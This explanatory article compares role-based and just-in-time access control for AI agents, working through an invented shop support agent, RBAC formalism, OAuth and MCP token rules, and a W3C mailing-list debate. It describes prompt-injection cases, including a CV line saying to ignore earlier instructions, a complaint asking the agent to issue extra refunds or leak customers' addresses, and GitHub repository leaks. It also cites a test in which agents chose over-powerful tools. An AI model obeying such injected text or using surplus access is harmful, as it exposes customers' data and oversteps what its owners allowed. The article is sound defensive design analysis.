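# Role-based and just-in-time access control for AI agents with closed or shared internal state

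## What are role-based and just-in-time access, and what is closed or shared state?

In computer security, access control determines who may do what to which resource. For decades, the "who" was a person or an ordinary program, but it can now also be an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. An agent needs permission for each action, such as looking up a customer record or issuing a refund, and there are two main ways to grant it. Under role-based access control (RBAC), permissions attach to a role, and whoever holds the role has them until an administrator withdraws the role. Under just-in-time (JIT) access, the agent gets a permission when it needs one, with limits on scope and time, and loses it afterwards.

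It is harder to predict what access an agent will need than what a conventional program will need. A conventional program's sequence of calls is written in its code, so an administrator can work out beforehand what it will touch. With an agent, the user typically states a goal and the agent chooses its steps as information comes in, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Their example is an assistant that has to turn a set of records into a report. It can process the records locally or send them to a service hosted by someone else. Both methods produce a report, so a finished report doesn't prove that the agent kept within what the user had authorised.

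### Permissions, credentials and roles

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers' messages. The agent has five permissions: read customer records, read orders, issue refunds, send email, and write to the shared notes. The shared notes are a running file on each open complaint, which the shop's staff also read.

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. An agent that has a tool may not have permission to use it in every way the tool allows. For example, the shop may have connected an email tool that can reach any address, while the agent's permission covers only customers with an open complaint. Permission for one operation also does not imply permission for another. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include the right to transmit it, so an agent allowed to read an order may not be allowed to forward it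 to a courier.

To use a permission, the agent presents a credential, a token or key that lets whoever holds it use that permission. The order database checks the token but not the agent's reason for wanting the order, which it usually has no way to check.

With role-based access, the shop's administrator would define a "support" role, attach the five permissions to it and assign the agent to that role (the formal model has more parts). These permissions are the role ceiling, the full set the role allows regardless of the current task. The agent could therefore issue a refund even while answering a customer who asks only about opening hours.

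With JIT access, a component outside the agent, called the issuer, holds the credentials and decides on each request for access. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the issuer might give the agent a credential that can read only that order for ten minutes, and no refund credential. A task-scoped permission is one that covers only what one named task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual argument for JIT access, which is that broad credentials issued in advance suit agents badly because an agent does not know beforehand which tool or object a task will require.

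Defenders of either method can appeal to the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) traces the principle's formal statement to the 1970s and words it in terms of a "designated function". If that function is the whole job of customer support, the role with five permissions satisfies the principle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, would limit an agent to the permissions it strictly needs to complete its task. By that standard, the refund permission is unnecessary in most of the shop's conversations. Part of the disagreement between roles and JIT access is about whether to judge what an agent needs by its whole job or by its current task.

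### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Surplus permissions matter more because people other than an agent's owner can steer it. In prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A human recruiter who found the line would not obey it, but a language model that screens applications might, since it receives both the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as text.

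A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone leads into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

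Nobody had stolen a credential, and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which ran with authority from both the user and the company but could not specify which it was using for which file. He proposed replacing file names with what he called capabilities, single objects that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user could then have passed the compiler only files that the user had the right to write to.

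*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. The shop's agent fits this description. Suppose a customer writes in about a late parcel and adds a line telling the agent to refund three other orders. If the agent obeys, the payment system will process the refunds because the agent has permission to issue them. The Record adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models, so designers have good reason to ask how much a confused agent could do, and for how long.

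### A rule from a mailing list

One suggestion is that whether an agent should get its permissions from a role or just in time depends on what the agent shares with others. It comes from an email exchange on 16 September 2025 on the mailing list of the Autonomous Agents on the Web (WebAgents) Community Group, a discussion group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web.

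Lorenzo Moriondo, a member of the list, opened it by recommending Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues' *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). *Virtual Agent Economies* is about markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and its central term is permeability, the extent to which events inside such a market can influence the human economy outside, and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues worry about contagion, in which a crash among fast-trading agents could spill over into ordinary people's finances if the market is permeable enough. Permeability in this sense is a property of a whole economy, and they stress that no single actor controls it.

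Joshua Cornejo, who works on authorisation software, replied that the answer depends on how each agent works internally and externally. If its internal boundaries are a closed system ("not sharing"), roles can manage its external interactions. If they are an open system ("sharing"), whoever assigns the agent's tasks has to limit its interactions, and he named just-in-time access control as the way to do this. He added that nothing works if agents merely coexist, as in the Wild West.

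Cornejo's whole rule is two bullet points in a short email, without data or a worked-out argument. He did not define "sharing". The word most naturally refers to the agent's internal state, but he could also have meant shared tools or shared accounts. The second half of the rule is as much about who sets the limits as about when. An administrator writes a role once for everybody who will ever give the agent work, whereas under JIT access as Cornejo described it, the person assigning a particular task sets the limits for that task.

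Moriondo was not persuaded, and asked which level of permeability should be the default and where the boundaries lie. Cornejo dismissed this in his second email. He argued that an agent is a process and can be controlled as a human is, by checking whether it has the credentials for what it is attempting. He added that the user's roles already govern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools and data sources. In his last reply, Moriondo held that once an agent has autonomy, "the only variable that matters" is how permeable its boundaries are to the outside. A boundary can surround a single agent or a system of many, and each boundary should have its own permeability profile.

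The two men were partly arguing about different things. A credential determines whether the support agent may open a customer's record. Permeability concerns where the contents go after the agent reads them, and what outside input changes the agent's behaviour. An agent can pass every credential check and still be very permeable. Moriondo's point therefore makes "closed" and "open" look too coarse, since an agent may be closed at one boundary and wide open at another, but it does not refute the rule.

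Cornejo had drawn the line differently seven months earlier, in a talk to the same group on 24 February 2025 called "Wall-E wants to do what?". Andrei Ciortea (2025) later posted the abstract and recording to the list. According to the abstract, role-based, policy-based and attribute-based access control work well for an agent with "a single, well-defined persona", but stop working when an agent does one task in one persona and then moves on to another. Access must then begin when somebody allocates the task and end when the task is complete. The abstract does not mention sharing.

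Openness of state and stability of the job can therefore vary independently. Suppose the shop's agent only ever does support, but its notes are open to another company's agent. The September email points to just-in-time access for this agent, while the February abstract points to a role. The recommendations are reversed for an agent that shares nothing but does support in the morning, payroll in the afternoon and purchasing in the evening. Anyone applying "Cornejo's rule" in either case has to decide whether to follow the email or the abstract.

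In February 2026 Cornejo told the list that *Intelligent AI Delegation* seemed to validate his just-in-time premise, but it does so only in part. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero recommend just-in-time access for high-stakes domains such as healthcare, and standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. This supports the method, but they choose between the two kinds of access mostly by a third criterion, the size of the stakes. Their description of high-stakes work includes tasks that need a lot of sensitive context, which is a little closer to Cornejo's concern. Their paper is also a design proposal, so it cannot validate a premise the way an experiment could.

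### Degrees of closed and shared state

An agent's internal state is its context (the text the model receives at each step), memory, plans and intermediate results. The state is closed if other agents cannot read or write it and see only the agent's messages and actions. It is shared if other agents can read or write it or a memory store that the agent uses.

"Closed" here means closed to other agents, not to the people who oversee the agent. The shop can show outsiders nothing and still log every step of its agent's work for its own staff, and it would be unwise not to keep that log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles alongside least privilege. An agent that also hid its state from its owner would fail on the first three, however well defined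 its role was. Conversely, two agents may share everything with each other and leave no log that a person could follow.

There are several steps between fully closed and fully shared state. Suppose too many of the shop's parcels go missing, so the shop arranges for its support agent to deal directly with the courier company's agent.

In the most closed arrangement, the two agents only exchange messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025, assumes this arrangement. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that neither agent can see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. Each sees only a public card that describes the other agent, an identifier for the task, the states the task passes through, and whatever messages and results the other agent sends. The shop's support agent can ask the courier's agent where a parcel is and get an answer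 without sharing the complaint history.

Closed state stops others from reading or directly editing an agent's state, but they can still influence the agent through the content they send it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats any configured channel between two agents as running both ways, because even in an apparently one-way delegation, the returned content can influence the agent that delegated the task, for example through an injected prompt. The courier's agent cannot open the support agent's memory, but its reply about the parcel still enters the support agent's context.

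The next step is a common memory store. To avoid relaying messages, the shop gives the courier's agent access to the shared notes. The risk depends on whether that agent can only read the notes or also write to them. With read access, customers' details can leave the shop. If the courier's agent can also write, and the support agent consults the notes, a false or hostile entry can affect how the support agent handles a later case, perhaps weeks after anyone last thought about the entry.

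At the fully shared end, the two agents work from a single transcript that holds every message and tool result. When the support agent looks up a customer, the courier's agent can also see the address and past refunds. A permission can't let the support agent read this information but forbid it from passing it on, because reading it adds it to the shared transcript.

The support agent can keep the same five permissions through all of these steps, including when it first messages the courier's agent and when the shop opens the notes. But "write to shared notes" used to mean leaving a remark for a colleague, and now it means sending that remark to another company.

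## How does a role limit what an agent can do?

Security researchers developed the formal model behind roles in the 1990s for human employees. The system's check on each request needs little change for agents, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which permissions the role should contain.

### The formal model

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave an early formal description of role-based access control in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Many people then thought that businesses could rely on discretionary access control, in which a user who controls a file decides who else may use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that the organisation often owns the information its employees work with, and wants access to depend on their jobs. For example, a hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting the doctor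 pass that right on to a nurse.

Their model has three rules. A user can carry out an operation only while acting in a role, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must include the operation. These are necessary conditions, so an organisation can add further restrictions. The shop could let its support agent issue refunds but cap each one at the price of the order.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) restated the idea in terms of four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. For simplicity, it treated a user as a human being, but noted that the concept could include "intelligent autonomous agents". Two relations connect the sets. User assignment (UA) pairs users with the roles they have, and permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with the roles they belong to. A user can have several roles, and a role can have several users.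 The same is true of permissions and roles.

Keeping the two lists separate makes roles easy to administer. Jobs change less often than the people who do them, so PA stays fairly stable while UA changes often. If the shop starts a second support agent, the administrator adds one pair to UA and doesn't change PA.

A session is a period of work in which a user activates some or all of her roles. For a session *s*, the permissions in force are:

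permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every role *r* in roles(*s*)

The system combines the permissions that PA attaches to each role active in the session. Suppose the shop splits the support role in two. "Refunds" contains only the permission to issue refunds, and "enquiries" contains the other four. A session has four permissions if only "enquiries" is active, and all five if both roles are.

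Sandhu and colleagues say sessions support least privilege because a user with a powerful role can leave it inactive until she needs it. In their base model, however, the user alone chooses which of her roles are active. Leaving a role inactive protects a careful employee from her own mistakes, but it protects an agent much less, because an injected instruction to issue a refund can also lead the agent to activate the refunds role. Separating the roles an agent holds from the roles it has active is therefore useful mainly if something outside the agent controls activation.

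Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The formula then includes every permission that PA attaches to an active role or to any role junior to it. Hierarchies save administrators from listing common permissions repeatedly, but they make it easy to grant more than intended. If the shop's "supervisor" role inherits from "support", "warehouse" and "accounts", an agent with the supervisor role gets the permissions of all three.

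### Keeping two jobs apart

Separation of duty means that nobody can complete a sensitive process alone. For example, whoever initiates a payment should not also authorise it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least 2. No user may have *n* or more of the roles in *rs*. If *rs* contains four purchasing roles and *n* is 3, an employee can have at most two of them.

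The dynamic form uses the same kind of pair but limits which roles can be active together in a session. An employee could therefore have both the initiating and authorising roles, as long as she didn't activate them at once. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version was more precise, since it let one person do both jobs but never authorise a payment she had initiated. To enforce this, the system has to know who initiated each payment. A rule about active roles alone would not catch someone who initiates a payment in one session and authorises it in the next.

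Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duty breaks down if one person has two user identifiers. This matters more for agents, because they are easy to copy. Suppose the shop has one copy of its agent propose refunds and another approve them. Each copy has its own identifier and only one of the two roles, which satisfies the static rule. But both copies run on the same model and may read the same customer's message, so a hidden instruction that tricks one into proposing a refund could well trick the other into approving it.

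The proposal led to an American industry standard, INCITS 359, which NIST dates to 2004. One of the proposal's arguments for dynamic separation resembles the case for JIT access. Ferraiolo and colleagues wanted permissions to last no longer than the duty that requires them, which they called "timely revocation of trust". They added that people had generally ignored this part of least privilege "for reasons of expediency".

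### One refund, from tool call to decision

A customer writes to the shop that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and decides to refund £30. The model has only produced structured text with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The program that hosts the model reads this text, attaches the agent's credential and sends the request to the payment system.

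The payment system checks that the credential is genuine and reads from it which agent and session the request belongs to. It then works out the session's permissions with the formula above. If they include "issue refunds" and the amount is within the cap, it pays the refund and logs it. Otherwise it refuses, and the host passes the refusal to the model as the result of the call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that systems should decide on access separately for each tool call. Checking a broad credential only once, when the agent starts up, implicitly approves everything the agent does with it afterwards.

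The decision depends only on the session, the operation and the order. The agent's context, memory and plan can therefore stay private, and the check works equally well on a model that nobody knows how to interpret. To this extent, the formal model supports the first half of Cornejo's rule, that roles can manage an agent whose internal state is closed. But because the check doesn't examine the agent's reasoning, the payment system will also pay a refund that the agent requests in response to an injected instruction.

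The damage then depends on how the shop has defined the permission. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank where a teller enters deposits and an accounting supervisor corrects them. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, and they differ only in the program they run and what it writes to the log. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore attach roles to "transactions", which are procedures bound to particular data. The shop could do the same with a permission to "refund an order to the card that paid for it". An attacker might trick an agent with this permission into refunding the wrong order. If the agent could write freely to the payments database, the attacker could have it send money anywhere.

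### Whose permissions the agent uses

When an employee asks an agent to do something, the resource could check the employee's role, the agent's role or both. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get its authority. A user can delegate it, or the organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. A system can also allow only what both the user's and the agent's permissions include.

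Suppose two of the shop's employees use the support agent. The manager has all five support permissions and can also run payroll. The trainee can only read customer records and orders.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do for the manager | What it can do for the trainee | Whom the log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows the user's role | All five support tasks, and payroll | Read customer records and orders | The employee |
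| Has its own role | All five support tasks | All five support tasks | The agent |
| Gets the intersection | All five support tasks | Read customer records and orders | Both, if the system passes on both identities |

Borrowing is the easiest to set up, because the agent uses the employee's login or token. The trainee can't get a refund through the agent that he couldn't issue himself. However, if the agent reads a malicious message while working for the manager, the message could get it to use her access to payroll. If a salary then changes, the log shows the manager's name whether she or the agent changed it. An opinion piece in ITPro, *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, adds that an agent can inherit its creator's permissions and stay active after that person has moved to another job. An executive at JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, wrote the piece, so he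 has an interest in the problem, but the problem follows directly from how borrowing works.

Giving the agent its own identity keeps it away from payroll and separates its actions from the staff's in the log. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends this arrangement and a specific scope for each agent. But the trainee can now get a refund by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Only the agent's name appears in the log, so an investigator would have to match the time of the refund against chat records to find out who requested it.

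The intersection deals with both problems. *Authorization Architectures* argues for checking both sides because a user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The system needs both identities to work out the intersection, so it can also log both. The host has to pass the employee's identity all the way to the payment system, which can't work out the intersection if the credential identifies only the agent.

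Some requests also come from customers or the courier company's agent, who have no staff role, and an overnight job may have no user at all. The shop could create a "customer" role, but an ordinary permission to read orders covers everybody's orders. A rule that lets each customer see only her own orders is easier to write in access control models based on attributes or relationships.

An entry with both names still doesn't show which text in the agent's context led to the refund. *Authorization Architectures* holds that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it. It finds few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. To investigate a suspicious refund properly, the shop would need a record of what the agent had read as well as the payment log.

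### Why roles grow too wide

Taking the intersection of the user's role and the agent's role helps little if both are too wide. An agent's needs are hard to predict, and Steinder and Franke (2026) even claim in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody can declare an agent's permissions at deployment if it discovers and calls services as it reasons. An administrator who has to write a role anyway will try to cover every task the agent might receive, so the role will usually grant more than any one task needs.

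An administrator learns of a missing permission when a task fails and somebody complains, but an extra permission causes no failure that would reveal it. The ITPro piece describes how extra permissions commonly build up. A team connects an agent to an existing account for a trial, the trial turns into everyday use, and the original token stays active while new tasks bring further permissions. The shop could write a separate narrow role for every kind of task, but it would then have many roles to manage. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues already described large systems with hundreds or thousands of roles, and they called managing them "a formidable task".

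Parkinson and colleagues show how much surplus access an agent can have, using the example of a coding assistant that works on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code in repositories. The assistant connects through GitHub's MCP server. If the user gives it a classic access token with the "repo" scope, the assistant gets around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository that is open to the user. To summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

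This is a borrowed role in practice, since the token gives the assistant the user's access. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and a token that could only read that repository would fit the summary. It would no longer be enough if the user then asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the next task might involve another repository. A user who doesn't want to keep replacing tokens has a reason to choose the broader one.

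Parkinson and colleagues also cite two figures to show that least privilege is rarely achieved in practice. Both figures come from earlier research on ordinary accounts and scripts, not AI agents.

The lower figure, that identities used only 1% of their permissions, is from Microsoft (2023), in a blog post of 30 March about new security products. An identity here is any account with access to cloud services, whether a person or a program uses it. According to the same post, more than 60% of the identities were completely inactive, so abandoned accounts probably explain much of the low figure. The 1% therefore doesn't show what share of its permissions a typical working account used.

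Microsoft's other figures for permission use are similarly low but measure different things. The *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) says that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions granted to them. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024), which uses data from 2023, says that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used across 209 million identities. With that many identities, 51,000 must be the number of different kinds of permission, so the 2% isn't comparable with the earlier 1% and doesn't show an improvement. Microsoft sells tools for managing permissions, so its figures call for some caution, but they all point to a large surplus of permissions.

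The higher figure, 99.8%, comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 447,238 workflows, automated scripts that do jobs such as testing new code, in 213,854 GitHub repositories. The study classed workflows as over-privileged if they had write access to the repository where read access should be enough. GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, so the figure mainly shows that developers almost never narrowed the default. This is probably the more useful of the two findings for agents, because the person who connects an agent to a service will often accept whatever access the setup page proposes.

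An agent may use permissions that its task doesn't require. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Narrower roles would remove some of those choices, but how much a role's limits reduce successful attacks has to be measured separately.

### What a well-drawn role still permits

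Even if the shop gives the support agent only the permissions that its job requires, the agent still has to read customers' private records, read messages that anyone can send, and reply by email. In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

An attacker could order something cheap, open a complaint about it and add a line asking the agent to include the addresses of the last ten customers in its reply. The agent's role allows it to read customer records and send the email, even if the shop allows email only to customers with an open complaint, because the attacker is one of them. The access checks correctly allow both actions, but the addresses still leave the shop. The harm comes from the sequence of actions, and Sandhu and colleagues had said that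 controlling sequences of operations was outside the scope of RBAC and would need additional controls.

Similar leaks have occurred on GitHub. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The ITPro piece mentions a more recent demonstration with GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside repositories, in which researchers used a routine issue to make the agent retrieve private information and post it in public comments.

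The 2025 leak was possible partly because the token gave broad access. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a fine-grained token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented it. But this works only when the task doesn't need the private material. If the user wants to move some private code into a public repository, the agent needs to read the private code and write to the public repository, so even a role fitted exactly to the task has to allow both.

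Dynamic separation of duty doesn't solve this problem, because deactivating a role doesn't remove what the agent has read from its context. The shop could put "read customer records" and "send email" in separate roles and forbid any session from having both active. The agent would then read the records, deactivate that role, activate the email role and write its reply with the addresses still in its context.

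Parkinson and colleagues propose that the issuer should track what a session has already accessed. They build on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" from October 2025, which says that one session should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change something. Under their proposal, a session that has read private data counts as holding it until someone discards the session's context, even if the permission to read has expired. In a simulated attack with illustrative settings, a prompt-injected agent reads private repositories and then tries to publish through a public one. The issuer refuses both before and after withdrawing all the read permissions. Nobody has yet tested the design on working agents.

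Such a rule would also block a lot of legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues accept that moving private code to a public repository would require either a one-off approval from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the material first. The rule would disrupt the shop more, because its support agent's ordinary job is to read a stranger's complaint, look up the customer's record and email a reply. An employee might have to approve every reply that drew on a customer's record.

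## How does just-in-time access tie a permission to one task?

Just-in-time access bases permissions on the current task rather than the whole job. The idea is much older than AI agents, and most of the mechanisms come from ordinary web security. The new part is that software, often a second language model, has to work out which permissions a task requires from a few sentences describing it.

### From least privilege to task-based control

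The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could set up an employee's access separately for every task. That reason is weaker for agents, because an agent's task already arrives as text that a computer can process.

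Roshan Thomas proposed task-based authorization controls in 1997 with Ravi Sandhu, who also worked on the 1996 role model. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) summarises the approach as bundling permissions into tasks. A user gets only the permissions an activity requires and keeps them only while the activity lasts.

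Companies later applied a similar idea to their human administrators. An employee can activate the administrator role for a few hours when a server needs repair, often after giving a reason or getting a colleague's approval, instead of holding the role permanently. The employee has every permission in the role during those hours, so the access is limited in time but not to the repair. A grant to an agent can be limited to both a short time and a single task.

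### The life of a grant

The broken £30 lamp from the earlier example is order 4417. Refunding it with just-in-time access takes five steps, and the shop has to trust something different at each one.

Cornejo's September email left the agent's limits to whoever assigns its tasks, which is sensible if that person is an employee. But the shop's support agent gets most of its tasks from customers. If a customer's message counts as the task, a stranger helps set the agent's limits.

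The issuer then decides which permissions the task requires. The shop has to trust how the issuer decides and everything the issuer reads, including the descriptions of the available tools.

Next, the issuer makes a credential, usually a signed token that lists the permissions and an expiry time. Anyone who gets the signing key can make valid tokens, so the shop has to protect it. The shop also has to trust the program that keeps the token for the agent, because most of these are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The agent still needs a permanent credential to identify itself to the issuer, but that credential shouldn't give it access to anything else.

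When the agent requests the refund, the payment system checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it covers this operation. The shop relies on the payment system to make all these checks, and on the agent having no other way to reach the money. An administrator password forgotten in the agent's files would let the agent bypass the checks.

Finally, the permission expires or the issuer revokes it. Expiry needs only a working clock, but to revoke a permission at the end of a task, the system must detect that the task has ended. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes AgentSentry, a system for agents on mobile phones that creates permissions based on the user's task and automatically revokes them when the task is complete. For example, while registering the user for an app, the agent may read emails that could contain a verification code, but it may not send or forward emails.

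If the agent reports completion, an injected instruction could make it keep the task open, so an expiry time is still a useful backstop. Revocation also has to reach the resource. A payment system that checks only the signature and expiry time will continue to accept a token the issuer has cancelled.

### Which permissions a task requires

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, who work at the network equipment company Cisco, define the permission set for a task *t* as pairs of a tool and a transaction:

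Π = { (*s*, *tx*) : *s* ∈ τ_tools(*t*), *tx* ∈ τ_trans(*t*, *s*) }

Here τ_tools(*t*) is the set of tools the task needs, and τ_trans(*t*, *s*) is the set of transactions, such as reading or writing, that it needs on tool *s*. For the lamp, the agent needs three tools: orders, payments and email. It has to read the order, issue a refund and send a reply, so:

Π = { (orders, read), (payments, refund), (email, send) }

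This leaves out two of the support role's five permissions, reading customer records and writing to the shared notes. But the pairs don't specify which order the agent may refund, how much it may pay or whom it may email, so an agent with (payments, refund) could refund every order in the shop. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to be narrower than a whole tool or dataset, for example by letting an agent read only specific rows. For the lamp, the refund permission should cover only order 4417, up to £30, for the next few minutes.

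The formula also doesn't specify where the two functions come from. In traditional task-based systems, an administrator lists known tasks and their permissions in a table. Fleming and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for agents, which come up with tasks nobody listed, so they replace the table with a language model. Their argument is convincing for a general office assistant but weaker for the shop, where perhaps a dozen kinds of request would cover most of the support desk's work and an administrator could write the table in an afternoon.

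### What the OAuth standards contribute

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program get a token to act for a user without learning the user's password. Its "authorization server" acts as the issuer. An ordinary OAuth token carries scopes, which are short labels such as "orders:read" whose meaning each service defines. Three extensions help fit a token to one task.

Token exchange lets a program swap one token for another. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives an example in which a service trades the token it received for one that works at a single backend service and lasts one minute. The request can identify both the user and the program acting for her. If the new token carries both identities, the resource can check that both have permission for the requested action.

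The exchange does not normally cancel the original token. If the shop's agent uses a broad token to get a narrow one and keeps both, an attacker who takes over the program hosting the agent can use the broad one. The shop should therefore keep the broad token in a component outside the agent and pass only the narrow one to the agent's host.

A request can also produce more access than the task needs. If it names several services and several scopes, Jones and colleagues interpret it as asking for every scope at every service. Suppose the lamp refund requires reading orders and writing to payments, and the host asks for one token with "read" and "write" at both services. That token would also allow writing to orders and reading payments, which the task doesn't need. Using a separate token for each service would avoid this.

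Resource indicators, from RFC 8707, let a program name the service where it intends to use a token. The issuer can then mark the token for that service, so other services can refuse it. A thief who steals a token for the order database can't use it at the payment system if the payment system checks the marking.

RFC 9396 defines rich authorization requests, which can carry structured data where a scope is only a label. The program could request permission to refund up to £30 on order 4417, which supplies the details missing from the pairs in Π. The payment system has to understand and enforce those fields, or the token is no narrower in practice than one with a "refund" scope. These standards can describe a permission precisely, but the issuer still has to decide whether the refund is justified.

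### Asking for more access under the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, dated 28 July 2026, for access to tools over the protocol. Authorization is optional, and the rules apply to tool servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A server that communicates through a local program's standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

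Where the rules apply, they tie each token to one server. The client, which is the program that connects the agent to the tools, must name the intended server in every token request, and a server must reject any token not issued for it. The rules on scopes are mostly recommendations. A server that receives a request without a token should reply with the required scopes, and the client should ask for only those. If the reply contains no scopes, the client requests all the scopes that the server advertises.

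The reason given for this fallback in Model Context Protocol's security guidance is that a general-purpose client usually doesn't know enough about a service to choose scopes, so the issuer and the user can decide at the consent screen. The same guidance lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes that mistake, a client that follows the protocol can end up with a very broad token.

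If an agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse with an "insufficient scope" error that lists the missing scopes. The client can then start a "step-up" to get a new token. It should request the missing scopes along with all those it has requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions needed for other operations.

Suppose the shop's agent handles a morning of complaints this way. The first customer asks about a parcel, so the client gets permission to read orders. The second wants a refund, so the client adds the refund scope, and a third complaint requires the email scope. When someone then asks about opening hours, the token still carries all three permissions. By lunchtime, the agent could have most of the permissions that a support role would have given it at the start of the day.

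Step-up therefore grants permissions just in time but doesn't withdraw them when the task ends. Permissions can build up faster if servers follow the guidance and add related scopes that are often useful together, which saves repeated requests. The shop could avoid the problem by starting a fresh authorization for each ticket and discarding the token afterwards, but it would have to build this itself, and its staff or customers might see more consent screens.

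### Who or what decides

The issuer can use fixed rules to decide whether to grant a permission. For example, it could permit a refund if the customer is logged in, the order belongs to her account, the parcel arrived in the last 30 days and the amount is no more than she paid. The rules give the same answer every time, and nothing a customer writes in the ticket can change them, but they only work for tasks that somebody foresaw.

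A trained classifier can handle more variety. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 205 people about the data they would let a personal assistant share. To spare users constant permission requests during a task, they then built a predictor that combines a user's own past decisions with those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time. Their method is a sensible way to guess how a user would answer, but it wouldn't help the shop decide on refunds, because most customers would approve their own.

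A language model can interpret a task even when no rule or history exists for it. In the design by Fleming and colleagues, the model gets the agent's goal, a list of tools with a risk score for each, and standing principles such as a preference for read-only access. The model then writes the policy Π, gives the task a risk score, and estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If either the task's risk score or the uncertainty is over a threshold, the request goes to a person.

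In one example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has 7.0, so the task gets the higher score, 9.5. The model's uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their thresholds, 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so a security analyst has to approve the request before the agent gets a token that lasts about ten minutes. An agent that only reads new sales leads and posts a count to a chat channel gets a risk of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so the issuer approves its request automatically.

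These numbers are illustrations, since Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments. They acknowledge that someone still has to show that the model's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Taking the highest individual risk also misses dangerous combinations, such as reading customer records and sending email, which might each score only 3. Having the language model calculate the risk score is also odd, because a few lines of ordinary code could find a maximum and wouldn't be vulnerable to prompt injection.

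A person can notice things the rules don't cover, but is slow and gets tired of approving requests. Tomašev and colleagues would require human or third-party approval only where appropriate in high-stakes work. Zhou and Zhang describe policies in which users set reusable answers of "allow", "ask" or "deny" depending on an action's consequences. With such a policy, the shop could let fixed rules decide ordinary refunds and have an employee decide any over, say, £100.

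### Deciding once or at every call

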